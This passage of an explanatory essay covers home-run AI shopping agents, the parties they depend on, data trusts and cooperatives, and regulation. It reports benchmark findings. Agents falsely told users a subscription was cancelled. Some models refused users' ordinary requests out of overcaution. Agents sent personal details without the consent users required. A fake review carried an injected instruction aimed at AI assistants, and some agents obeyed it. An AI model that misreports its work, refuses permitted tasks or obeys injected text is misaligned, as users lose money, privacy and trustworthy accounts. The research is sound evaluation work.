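Demand for Ai2's models has been modest too. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of them between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with 153.6 million downloads of Qwen in February alone. Most people choose a model for what it can do, and few need the training data that makes OLMo valuable to researchers.

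Pooling computers over the internet lets people train models without a data center, but slow connections limit the size of the model. INTELLECT-1, which was trained this way, performed about as well as open models from 2023. Its makers then used the same approach to train Alibaba's QwQ-32B further, which saved them the cost of building a model from scratch but kept them dependent on Alibaba. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American companies released in early 2026 were also adapted from Chinese ones, Wallstreetcn reports.

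A home agent doesn't need a billion-dollar model, however. Training OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter version took about 1,000 Nvidia chips for 56 days, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A government or a foundation could easily afford that. In Ai2's own tests, the model came close to Alibaba's Qwen model of the same size, released seven months earlier.

Nvidia supplied $77 million of Ai2's $152 million in funding, so even this alternative depends partly on a chip company. The conflict of interest is mild, because outsiders can inspect everything that went into the models, and Nvidia gains if people use them.

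Users could also pay for their own models. If staff, data and failed experiments raised the full cost to ten times that of the training run, two new models a year would cost $55 million, or about $28 a year for each of the two million households that use Home Assistant. Home Assistant's subscribers already pay more than that for remote access. But Nabu Casa provides remote access only to subscribers, whereas anyone could download a published model for free.

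## Which conflicts of interest remain in the search, tools and apps around the agent?

An agent that runs on its user's own hardware has no operator to take commissions, and its model may come from a maker with no interest in what the user buys. But the agent still has to buy from somebody. Suppose a person asks their fully local agent to buy the cheapest laptop with at least 16 GB of memory, for under $1,000. The model's training covered laptops, but not which ones are for sale today. To find a laptop and pay for it, the agent may go through five kinds of outside party.

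| Party | How it earns money | What it can hide, rank or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Fees per search, advertising, or both | Leave out some shops and put others first |
| Tool directory | Often nothing directly, though the makers of the listed tools gain users | Decide which tool comes first and what its maker may write about it |
| Add-on store | Donations, in OpenClaw's case; add-on authors may earn from shops | Promote some add-ons, which can then send the agent to particular shops |
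| Merchant's site | Sales, fees from other sellers, advertising | Bury cheaper laptops, reveal costs late, ask for personal details |
| Payment service | A fee from the merchant, and interest if the buyer borrows | Refuse the payment, promote its own credit, ask for proof of identity |

The payment service has little reason to prefer one laptop over another. With a 2% fee, it would earn $18 on a $900 laptop and $20 on a $1,000 one. It could earn far more from a loan, so an offer of credit at the checkout is a bigger risk than steering toward a more expensive laptop. The other four can do more to change which laptop the user buys.

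### Who sells search to a small agent

A search index is a stored copy of billions of web pages, arranged so that a program can quickly find the ones that match a query. Few companies maintain a large one. Many search tools, including SearXNG, a program that some people run at home, pass queries to someone else's index.

Google used to sell small developers searches of the whole web at a published price of $5 per 1,000, after 100 free searches a day. The service no longer accepts new customers and will close on January 1, 2027, according to its documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, an announcement from January 2026, Google offered a free search box for up to 50 websites and told anyone who needs the whole web to contact the company. Google publishes no prices for whole-web search, so developers have to fill in a form and wait for a quote, as heise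 online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports.

Microsoft has also retired its Bing search services for developers. Brave, a browser company that sells access to its own search index, reports that Microsoft steered customers toward a search feature in its product for building AI agents. Google and Microsoft both sell agents or the tools to build them, so anyone using their indexes for an independent agent has to accept a competitor's terms.

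Developers who want a large search index that belongs to neither Google nor Microsoft have few choices. Brave claims an index of more than 30 billion pages and charges from $5 per 1,000 searches, with some free credits. It advertises its service as "the only viable option for AI app makers", but this ignores smaller indexes such as that of Mojeek, a British search engine.

A household can easily afford Brave's price, since an agent that ran 200 errands a year with ten searches each would cost it about $10. But the household couldn't do much if its supplier raised the price, closed the service or left a shop out of its results.

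A search company that earns a fee per query gains little by listing one laptop above another. Price-comparison sites have a stronger motive to favor some listings because they have usually earned their money from sellers. *Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure* (2016) explains that most of these sites charge shoppers nothing, take a fixed payment for each buyer they refer, and cover only a small share of the sellers of any product. It also analyzes how such a site can benefit by disclosing only some of the prices it knows. An agent that asked one site could therefore miss the cheapest laptop even if every price it saw was correct. A user's own agent can reduce this problem by asking ten sites, which is tedious for a person but easy for software.

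### How listings sway the choice of tool

The agent may need a tool to compare prices or read a shop's catalog. It can find one in a directory where each tool's maker writes the description, so the descriptions also work as advertising.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool listings and made them choose one tool for each request. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class" or "popular", raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. Adding a checkable fact worked only about as well as one superlative.

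Praise in a tool's listing never persuaded these models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it did make them overlook numerical limits. One task needed 15 search results, and the models could choose a tool that returned 5 or one that returned 20. GPT-5.4-nano, the smaller model, picked the inadequate tool in 8% of trials when neither listing contained praise and in 68% when the inadequate tool's listing did. An agent that made this mistake while shopping for a laptop could miss most of the shops.

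The order of the listings mattered even more. When two listings were identical, the models chose the top one about 86% of the time. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, also used the first of two identical tools more often. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second position in one of Wang's exploratory tests.

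Whoever runs a directory or a shop controls the order of its listings and could sell the top place. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses 113,472 trials with seven models to express how much cues such as order influence shopping agents, as an equivalent change in price. It also explains why researchers can miss the effect of order. If an agent always buys the first of two products and the researchers swap the order half the time, the agent buys each product in 50% of the trials and appears to have no preference.

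Wang calls the main results provisional because checks on the wording of the praise are unfinished. The main tests also covered only two models. An exploratory test with five tools and four models gave similar results. Three of the models always picked the tool with the sales language, wherever it appeared in the list.

Directories could fix much of this by listing each tool's limits in separate fields and keeping sales text away from agents. When Wang did this, GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that could handle the task in 88% of trials with numeric limits, up from 49%. Users who control their agent software can also shuffle the list. *BiasBusters* (2025) ran each request five times, with the tools in a different rotation each time, to cancel the effect of order. A home agent could do the same for an expensive purchase and take the most common answer. Warning models that some tools were commercial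 partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

Add-on stores create a similar conflict. The author of a shopping skill could direct every search for a laptop to a shop that pays for referrals. A security scanner would probably pass the skill, because it wouldn't need to steal anything. OpenClaw relies on donations, so its store has little reason to promote authors who pay. A commercial store that most users depended on could charge for prominence or take a share of sales, as Apple and Google do with phone apps. But skills are mostly text files, so users could get them elsewhere more easily than they can get iPhone apps.

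### Forms and fake reviews

Once the agent reaches a merchant's site, the merchant decides what the agent sees and what to ask for in the checkout form. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested how 17 open-weight models handle this. Liu has since rebuilt the test from scratch, and the figures here are from the new version.

In the test, ordinary programs play the platform and the user, and the model acts as the agent between them. Liu wrote 192 booking situations in 16 areas, including flights, laptops and doctor's appointments. Each situation has a control version and nine variants that change one thing at a time, which makes 1,920 scenarios. In another 288 scenarios, the agent's task is to cancel a subscription.

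Each booking offers six options. The user wants the cheapest one that meets a stated requirement, and has given the agent a budget, some personal details, and rules about which details it may share without asking. One tempting wrong option meets the requirement and has the highest rating, but costs 10 to 25% more than the right one. To succeed, the agent has to do all of the following:

- place the order that the user would have placed, or none if nothing qualifies
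- send only the personal details that the service needs, and ask first where the user requires it
- stay within its spending authority
- report truthfully what it bought and for how much

Liu's final results cover 1,510 booking scenarios. Gemma 4 31B did best of the language models, succeeding in 82% of them, followed by gpt-oss-120B with 53%. The worst model succeeded in 2%. Gemma would fit on a gaming graphics card with its weights rounded to 4 bits, though Liu tested it without that extra rounding. A simple rule-based program with no language model succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question.

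The more successful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves. The most common breach of the user's rules, in 22% of the control episodes, was submitting a detail without the approval the user required. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the agent had skipped the user's consent rather than leaked something irrelevant.

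The table shows the results when Liu added some of the pressures. The last column is the change in the overall success rate, in percentage points.

| What Liu added | What it measured | Without it | With it | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two needless form fields marked "recommended" | Agent sent a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% | −14 |
| A review telling AI assistants to send two personal details | At least one of those details reached the provider | 0.7% | 41% | −8, for all types of fake review |
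| A "Sponsored" and "Best match" label, and the top place, for the tempting option | Agent booked it | 11% | 12% | 0 |
| A low-stock banner and countdown on the tempting option | Agent booked it | 11% | 14% | −1 |
| An optional extra ticked in advance | Agent bought an extra the user didn't want | 0% | 11.3% | 0 |

The ticked box had no overall effect because it also helped agents that would otherwise have forgotten an extra the user did want.

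A laptop seller needs a buyer's name, email address and delivery address, but if its form also asked for income, many of these agents would fill it in. Forms padded with such unnecessary questions raised the share of episodes in which the agent sent sensitive information, such as a Social Security number or a health condition, from 1.9% to 24%. People often run a model at home to keep such details from AI companies, and they would be poorly served if their agent then typed them into a shop's form.

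In the cancellation scenarios, the platform tried to keep the customer with a discount or a one-month pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three models accounted for nearly all of these acceptances. Across both sets, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation. In 184 of them, the agent told the user that it had canceled, and a user who believed this would keep paying. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, made 108 of these false reports, and six other models made the rest.

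Liu tested two ways to help two of the models. A checklist of the rules in the prompt raised success by 9 points for one and 5 for the other. A filter that removed promotional labels, reviews and optional fields before the model saw the page raised success by 5 and 4 points. The filter nearly eliminated oversharing in one model, but it didn't get either model to ask for consent.

The test is limited to plain English text pages with six options and a simulated user who always answers questions correctly. Liu tested no hosted models, so the results can't show whether a company's agent would have done better. Liu also turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it low, which may have made them easier to manipulate.

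### When the shop controls a long list

Liu's sponsored labels barely changed what agents bought, but *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found that similar commercial cues did far more harm. The Microsoft Research team built nine imitation marketplaces and 52 main tasks, each with about 70 products and exactly one best choice. They ran every task twice, once in a neutral shop and once in a shop that used eight common sales techniques to promote other products. The products and prices were the same in both shops, and the sales techniques used only true information.

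Agents based on five models bought the best product in 78.6% of episodes where the shop was neutral and 17.3% of those where it promoted particular products. They bought the promoted products 62.8% of the time, but bought the same products only 1.3% of the time when the shop wasn't promoting them. When they didn't buy the best product, their purchase usually met the user's stated preferences poorly.

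OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time in the neutral general store. That rate fell to 63% with sponsored placement alone, 75% when the store ranked favored products first, and 83% when it showed the full price only on the product page. The other techniques, such as badges and low-stock messages, each lowered the rate by 10 percentage points or less.

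Li and colleagues also tried a store with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, now with high reasoning, succeeded in 90% of neutral episodes and in none of the 50 with sales techniques. In all 50 of those, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements.

The short list is probably the most important of several differences that could explain why Liu found so little effect. An agent that can see all six options has no reason to stop searching too early, which is how the agents failed in the large store. Liu's user also gave a simple rule, to choose the cheapest option that qualified, whereas many of Li and colleagues' requests combined several preferences. When they reversed the order of two equally important preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought whichever product it had seen that best met the preference mentioned first.

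The choice of models explains less. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-27B. It booked the tempting option in only 9% of Liu's sponsored scenarios, but it never bought the best product in Li and colleagues' general store when the sales techniques were on. Some of that failure may have been general weakness, since Li and colleagues don't report how it did in the neutral store. Their use of eight techniques at once doesn't explain much either, because sponsored placement had such a large effect on its own. Nobody has yet varied the length of the list and the clarity of the user's rule with the same agents, so those two factors remain a likely but untested explanation.

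Neither study measures how often agents fail on real sites. Li and colleagues' test left out promotions of the best product and false claims by sellers, though both sometimes occur in real shops. Choosing from their large store is probably closer to buying a laptop online, and choosing from Liu's short list is closer to booking a local plumber.

Li and colleagues found a remedy that requires control of the agent software. Their software makes the model write down the user's requirements before browsing, then gives it a tool to check for unseen options and missing facts before buying. In the large store, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%, while similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 13%. The remedy worked much less well on Qwen3.5-27B, a model that could run at home. Its success rate in the general store was 4% with the new software, and 23% after further training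 on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the seller talks back

Some purchases involve haggling. In PrincipalBench, the test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, an AI model plays a stranger who questions and pressures the agent. In one example, the agent is selling its owner's used car and, as soon as the buyer asks, reveals the lowest price the owner would accept.

Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20% of cases and one failed in 46%. The other three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their own user's reasonable requests. For example, a model might refuse to summarize the user's own notes because they were confidential.

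Qwen3.5-27B failed in 75% of these cases, mainly through overcaution, yet it sent unnecessary personal details in 54% of Liu's scenarios with forms padded with extra fields. The model seems much more likely to withhold personal details when a stranger asks for them than when a form has a blank field for them. A user who judged it by its conversations would underestimate how much it shares at a checkout.

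A prompt with seven rules for loyal behavior kept the nine better models' failures at or below about 20%, but it didn't help the overcautious ones. Training small models to copy a better one reduced some failures but increased others. The researchers concluded that there is a basic trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much, though they tried only a few methods. People may also be better than AI models at persuading an agent. The first author works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so the company benefits from interest in this problem.

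### What a lone user can and can't change

Nobody can set a local agent to favor a phone plan that pays a commission. The user can also switch search suppliers, remove sponsored labels, shuffle lists and require a final check before paying. Customers of a hosted agent have to wait for the company to do these things, and the company may earn money from the labels.

Controlling the agent doesn't give the user control of the options it receives. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that a user's agent can make better choices by combining data that no single platform has. In their test with 15 people, the agent's top five suggestions included something the person later bought in 86.6% of cases when it had only their Amazon data, and in 90.0% when it also had their Google data. But the researchers accept that platforms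 would still find and supply the options for the agent to rank.

Running an agent independently could make some conflicts of interest worse, because a single customer has little bargaining power. A company whose agents place a million orders a year with a shop can threaten to take those orders elsewhere unless the shop shows its full prices on the first page. It can also compare thousands of purchases and notice that promoted laptops cost more. A person who buys one laptop every few years can do neither, and the shop loses almost nothing if it ignores or blocks their agent. The home user's searches are also easier to trace, since they come from a personal account with the search supplier, whereas a hosted agent can mix its customers' searches together.

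A company large enough to bargain for its customers can also bargain for itself. Suppose a shop adds a $20 service charge at the last step of every order. A large agent operator might persuade the shop to drop the charge for its customers and to pay the operator a $15 commission on each order. The operator would have a conflict of interest, but its customers would save $20 per order. A home user's agent would have no such conflict, but its user would pay the $20.

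## Can data stores, trusts and cooperatives give users control of what the agent knows?

Home users who can't bargain with a shop alone could do so together, and most plans for this start with their data. An agent is more useful when it knows its user, because it can book a flight without asking again about the user's wheelchair. That knowledge also makes the agent harder to leave, as Kapoor and colleagues warned, and the operator can use it against the user. If the agent has read that its user is moving house on Friday, an operator that earns commissions could choose that week to suggest a phone plan, when the user has no time to compare offers. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, warn that long use of assistants with memory can foster dependence and manipulation, especially among children and vulnerable people.

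One defense is to keep the knowledge somewhere the agent's operator doesn't control. Data stores, trusts and cooperatives all do this, and they differ mainly in who decides what an agent may see: the user, trustees, or an organization whose members vote.

### Personal data stores

A personal data store keeps a person's data in a place they choose and lets them grant and withdraw access to it. The best-known design is Solid, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, started at MIT. It works like this:

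1. The user opens a "pod", an online store for their files, with a hosting company or on their own server. They also get a web address that identifies them.
2. An app or agent asks for access to part of the pod, such as a folder of travel bookings.
3. The user allows it to read the folder, or to read and change it. The pod records this permission in a list.
4. The pod checks the list each time the agent asks for a file.
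5. If the user deletes the permission, later requests fail. Another agent can then use the same files, because Solid apps are meant to store data in shared formats.

If an agent kept its memory in a pod, its user could change agents by revoking the old agent's access and granting it to the new one. But the old agent's operator would still have whatever it had already copied. Few people run servers, so most would rent their pod and have to trust the host.

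Solid is about ten years old and has not caught on with the public. The government of Flanders, in Belgium, set up a company called Athumi to offer citizens pods, and other public bodies have run trials. No major consumer platform keeps its users' data in pods. Few people have a pod, so app makers have little reason to support them, which in turn gives people little reason to get one.

### Data trusts

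In a trust, trustees hold something for other people, the beneficiaries, and owe them a legal duty of loyalty. In their 2019 paper *Bottom-up Data Trusts*, legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence propose that people pool their data protection rights in a trust, such as the rights to see, move and delete their data. The trustees would use these rights for all the beneficiaries and negotiate with companies, and the beneficiaries could sue trustees who failed them.

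Data trusts could be "bottom-up" in the sense that people would choose among many of them. One might share health records generously with researchers while another shares almost nothing. Project Liberty's *What is a data co-op?* (2025) nevertheless calls trusts "more top-down" than cooperatives, because trustees make the decisions once people have joined.

Few people sue over a $30 loss, but the trustees of a data trust could demand the operator's records and pursue everyone's losses together. Beneficiaries also wouldn't have to judge every request for access themselves. However, trust law is much weaker in most of continental Europe than in Britain or the United States, and EU law treats data rights as personal rights that people can't give up. Trustees there could act for people but probably couldn't take over their rights.

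The idea has had little practical testing. Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead an initiative that backed three British pilots in 2021, including one for patients' medical records. None seems to have become a trust that the general public can join.

### Data cooperatives

In a data cooperative, members let an organization hold copies of their data, and they own and govern that organization together. *Data cooperative*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, points out that many bodies that call themselves data cooperatives aren't legally cooperatives. Users of those bodies may not be able to vote the managers out, as members of a cooperative can.

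MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores mainly health data. People open a free account when they join one of its research projects, and each account holder decides which projects may use their data. According to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*, an account doesn't make someone a member. Membership costs a one-time fee of CHF 40 and gives each member one vote at the general assembly, which elects the administration. Account holders who aren't members have the same rights over their data as those who are, and members who leave keep their accounts. MIDATA pays no dividends, and it doesn't pay for data because it thinks payment would tempt people to report too often or incorrectly.

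MIDATA was still active in June 2026, according to Online Info .ch's company listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft*. There seems to be no published count of its members, but evidently not all account holders have joined, since one of its stated purposes is to encourage more of them to do so.

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, had a more commercial purpose. Its free app connected to drivers' accounts with companies such as Uber and DoorDash, logged their hours, miles and pay, and showed them which work paid best. The cooperative sold combined data to city governments, as Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports. Members could share in any profits and serve on the elected board.

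Orchi, in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, says that Driver's Seat grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 by the end of 2022, and that users reported earning 13% more on average. Orchi wrote for the Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded the project, and doesn't compare users with drivers who didn't use the app. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed ten workers and only ten members, though the member count may leave out ordinary drivers. The directory named funding and competition for market share as the main challenges. A year later, Project Liberty reported that the cooperative had not been financially sustainable and survived only as part of a research project at Princeton.

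Ten workers at $80,000 each would cost $800,000 a year, or $160 for each of 5,000 drivers. The drivers paid nothing, so grants and data sales had to cover the whole cost.

Driver's Seat was not unusual among data cooperatives. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) studied six of them and found that funding, local conditions, the benefits to members, and dependence on large platforms affected their survival. Driver's Seat depended on the platforms for its data. *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, describes data cooperatives as rare and often small.

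### Europe's rules for data intermediaries

The European Union tried to help such organizations by making them easier to trust. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. Data cooperatives can count as intermediaries. A provider must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own purposes. When it helps individuals exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interest. This is close to the duty of loyalty that some American scholars want for agents, but it applies to intermediaries, so a company that simply runs an agent and remembers things about its users probably isn't covered.

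Only 27 providers signed up, against the 100 to 150 that the EU expected, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a page from the web analytics company SealMetrics. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Act and moving its working rules into other laws, mostly the Data Act, as Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* explains. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use an official EU label. SealMetrics adds that providers would no longer need a separate legal entity.

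The digital rights group EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could come to mean little if it is tied less closely to enforceable duties. A June draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (European Parliament, 2026) also proposed stronger registration and supervision. The EU's member governments agreed their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still need a deal with Parliament before the law changes.

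Lighter paperwork would save intermediaries some money, but it wouldn't bring them customers. The cooperatives that closed seem to have had more trouble earning income than getting permits.

### Versions for AI agents

AI agents could give data stores the everyday use they have lacked. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, an essay from December 2025, argues that people should keep their personal data separate from the AI systems that use it. Building good models and protecting data take different skills, he says, and each could then improve without waiting for the other. His data store would have to meet six requirements:

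- It collects all kinds of personal data, including what other systems have inferred about the user.
- Many different AI models can use it.
- It can prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that the data are accurate.
- The user controls who sees which parts, can withdraw access quickly, and can check who has looked.
- It resists attackers who want to change the data as well as those who want to read it.
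- People can use it without security training.

Schneier works for Inrupt, which Berners-Lee co-founded to develop Solid commercially, and discloses that he is extending Solid there for this purpose. Inrupt would therefore gain if people accepted the argument. He also says that no current AI system comes close to being as accurate and discreet as a personal assistant needs to be.

Mark Thompson, a reader of the essay, objected that if the agent itself fetches data from the store, a language model controls what is disclosed, and models don't follow access rules reliably. The store can block access to a folder, but once the agent has read a folder, only the model's behavior keeps its contents out of a shop's checkout form.

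In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how much depends on that judgment. Their system records the pages a user visits in their browser and prepares three versions of the record, and the user chooses which one an outside agent gets. The most detailed is the browsing history, with a summary of each page. The second is a list of keywords from those pages, which can still include a place or an illness. The third contains only entries from a fixed list of categories, so it can't include a name or address that isn't on the list.

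To measure how much privacy reduces the quality of an agent's work, the researchers had eight people in Japan browse as 20 fictional characters. A travel agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted Google model, then planned trips for each character, and the same model scored the plans out of five. The table shows the best version of each level.

| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
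| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile (name, age, date of birth, gender, address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords | 4.27 |
| Profile and browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues emphasize that an agent given categories achieved 97.2% of the score it achieved with the full history. That figure slightly overstates how well categories work, since an agent that knew nothing about the user achieved 53%. Adding the full history to the profile raised the score by 1.02 points, and adding the categories raised it by 0.90, so the categories, the most private level, kept about 88% of the benefit. That is still a small loss for withholding a list of every page someone has read.

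The result may not carry over to other tasks. Holiday ideas need only a rough sense of someone's tastes, but choosing a phone plan takes exact figures for calls and data. The scores are also rough, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters. The system was also less private than its design. An OpenAI model in the cloud picked the categories and received the detailed history. The researchers designed the software that controls access but didn't build it. All three levels came with the user's name and address, which a travel agent doesn't need to suggest a destination.

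Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave an agent more data. Their 15 participants downloaded their records from Google, Amazon and X, which EU law entitles people to do. Besides the shopping test, the agent suggested YouTube videos, and participants judged them without knowing which data it had used. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos when the agent had only their YouTube history and 61.6% when it also had their other records. The gain was largest for subjects they hadn't explored on YouTube, from 45.3% to 58.3%.

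Participants disguised identifying details before running the agent on Anthropic's hosted models. Wang and colleagues concede that this kind of personalization could give one AI company a fuller picture of someone than any platform ever had. They call this a temporary problem that better home hardware will solve. Until then, people who collect their data to escape the platforms may become more exposed to a model vendor instead.

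### What control of the data leaves undecided

Schneier claims that AI can't easily manipulate people who control their data store, because they can see and correct the data it uses. That protects users from an agent that relies on false or hidden information, but not from one whose operator earns a commission, because the operator can make it favor one plan over another without knowing anything about the user.

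Withholding data can even make steering easier. In the phone-plan example, plan A is worth $30 more to the user than plan B, and the agent picks B only if it gives the commission a weight above 0.6. Suppose the user hides their phone bills, and the agent can only guess that A is worth $110 and B $100. The gap is now $10, so any weight above 0.2 is enough for the agent to pick B. Bias also becomes harder to tell from an honest mistake, because the plans look similar given what the agent knows. Privacy still protects users against an operator that exploits their circumstances, such as the week they move house.

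Control over data also does less to prevent lock-in than promised. European regulators interpret the right to move data between services as covering what people supplied and what a service observed about them, but not what it inferred. Much of an agent's memory consists of inferences, for example that its user will pay extra to avoid a layover. Schneier's data store would include these inferences, but no law requires companies to put them there.

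### A cooperative that runs the agent

A cooperative could go further and run the agent itself, so that its members choose the model, the search supplier and the rule on commissions. In a February 2026 New York Times article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*, the economist Zoë Hitzig cites MIDATA when she suggests putting users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to them, as one way to stop AI companies from manipulating people as consumers. Her proposal concerns data rather than agents, and nobody seems to have built a member-owned agent yet.

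Sharing the upkeep would help a great deal. A rented server with eight graphics cards, enough for a large open model, costs about $11,700 a month at $2 per card-hour. If 584 members each used it two hours a day, it would run about 49 conversations at once on average, and each member would pay $20 a month. A cooperative of 5,000 would need nine servers, or $21 a member. Two engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, would add $5 a member. So for about $26 a month, members could have a good open model and people paid to install security updates, compared with about $20 for a subscription to a better hosted agent.

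Raising the money to start would be harder. A $40 joining fee from 5,000 members would bring in $200,000, enough for about six weeks. The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride service in New York, was short of money, and its founder personally guaranteed a $400,000 credit line to pay staff, according to The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*. The cooperative also promised drivers $30 an hour before it had the software to track their hours, according to Documented's *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*.

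Five thousand members running 200 errands each a year would place a million orders, or 10,000 per shop if spread evenly across a hundred shops. That might persuade a local chain to drop a service charge, but it would give the members little leverage over Amazon.

Ownership would change the conflict over commissions without ending it. Suppose the cooperative accepts the $50 on plan B and uses it to reduce everyone's fees. The member who gets plan B loses $30, and the members together gain $50. If every member bought a phone plan, each would come out $20 ahead. If only some did, they would subsidize the rest. The agent would be disloyal to the member it was working for, to benefit the group that owns it, and the members might well vote for that.

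Most members of a data cooperative probably wouldn't vote. Facebook let its users vote on its data policies for a few years. The last vote, in December 2012, was on a proposal to abolish the votes. About 670,000 of Facebook's roughly one billion users took part, and most of them opposed the change, but Facebook went ahead because it had said that a vote would be binding only if 30% of users took part. Members who have paid to join would surely vote at a higher rate, but low turnout would still leave a cooperative open to capture. If 150 of 5,000 members voted, a company could outvote them by recruiting 151 new members, for about $6,000 in joining fees.

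Managers also have their own interests, and they know far more than members about how the agent works. They might prefer a cheaper model, a bigger budget or a sponsor who keeps the organization running. Nationwide, a British building society owned by its customers, bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion in 2024 without asking them to vote. Its managers could argue that the deal was good for members. A cooperative's managers could say the same about a commission, and few members would be able to check.

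Members would also disagree about issues such as whether to sell combined shopping data or what the agent should refuse to do. MIDATA avoids much of this by letting each person decide how their own data is shared and putting only general rules to a vote. An agent cooperative could do the same with memory, but 5,000 people sharing nine servers can't each choose a different large model. Members who lost the vote on the model would have to accept the result or leave, and leaving would be easy only if they could take their agent's memory with them.

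## Can rules separate the agent from the platforms and model makers it depends on?

Most people will not run their own agent or join a cooperative that runs one. Several proposals would instead keep agents separate from the companies they deal with, so that people could choose an independent agent as easily as a phone app.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed such a rule for social media in 2020. They worried about Facebook's power to decide what billions of people read, but doubted that breaking up the company would help for long, since people join the network their friends use and one of the pieces would soon dominate. They wanted platforms to open their feeds to middleware, independent software that sits between a user and a platform and makes choices on the user's behalf. A newspaper or a church could offer a filter, and each user would pick one.

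Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, argued in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) for replacing platforms with shared rules for exchanging posts, like those email uses. Many companies could then offer competing apps and filters for the same network.

Banning companies from owning both a service and the businesses that depend on it is a much older idea. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from hauling most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad with its own coal mine could deny rail cars to other mines. A House committee approved a similar rule for the largest online platforms in 2021, but the full House never voted on it. Kapoor and colleagues mention a narrower version, which would stop large platforms from controlling agents through which people use particular services, perhaps in banking and healthcare.

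The newest proposal is a right to send an agent of one's choice, which is the core of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act.

| Proposal | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware | Platforms let outside software rank, label or filter what a user sees | Keeping those choices for the platform alone |
| Open protocols | Services that join follow shared public rules for exchanging posts | Nothing, because joining is voluntary |
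| Structural separation | A platform sells or closes its own agent | Owning an agent that deals with the platform for users |
| Right to send an agent | Large platforms admit the agent a user has chosen | Shutting out rival agents or giving the platform's own agent better access |

Separation is the most drastic of these options, but it wouldn't stop commissions. If Amazon had to sell its shopping agent, it could still pay the new owner $50 for each order. Google doesn't own Firefox, but Firefox depends on Google's money. A ban on ownership would therefore also need a ban on such payments or a duty of loyalty. Separation would also take away agents that many people like, and courts have been reluctant to go this far. In the search case, the judge declined to make Google sell Chrome.

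### What happened to middleware

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who likes the idea of middleware, set out its main difficulties in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Most of them apply to agents too.

She asked how everyone would get paid. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms share advertising revenue, but a filter that removes ads shrinks that revenue. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a user's agent could decide whether an article is worth a few cents. The agent could read the article first and provably forget it if it decides not to buy, so the publisher would lose nothing. This is still a research idea, and publishers would have to trust it.

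Privacy is harder, because a person's feed consists of posts by other people who haven't agreed to share them with a filtering company. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but it collected data on up to 87 million. Running the filter on the user's device avoids most of this problem, because the posts never reach another company. An agent that reads mail raises the same problem, so a local model protects the user's correspondents as well as the user.

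Platforms would also have to build and secure the connections, and each middleware company would have to repeat work such as reviewing posts in dozens of languages. Shared basic moderation, with optional filters on top, would reduce this duplication. Language models have made sorting posts much cheaper than it was in 2021.

Low demand may be the proposal's biggest weakness. Few people change their browser's search engine, and choosing a feed filter takes more thought. Defenders can reply that a minority who switch still put pressure on the platform, but that works only if the platform notices them leaving.

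Bluesky, a social network that grew out of a Twitter project partly inspired by Masnick's essay, is the largest trial so far. Its users have made tens of thousands of custom feeds, and since March 2024 anyone has been able to run a labeling service that others can subscribe to. The company still does the basic moderation. Bluesky shows that the technology works with tens of millions of accounts. The protocol lets people move their accounts, but nearly all of them are on the company's own servers, a concentration also seen in email.

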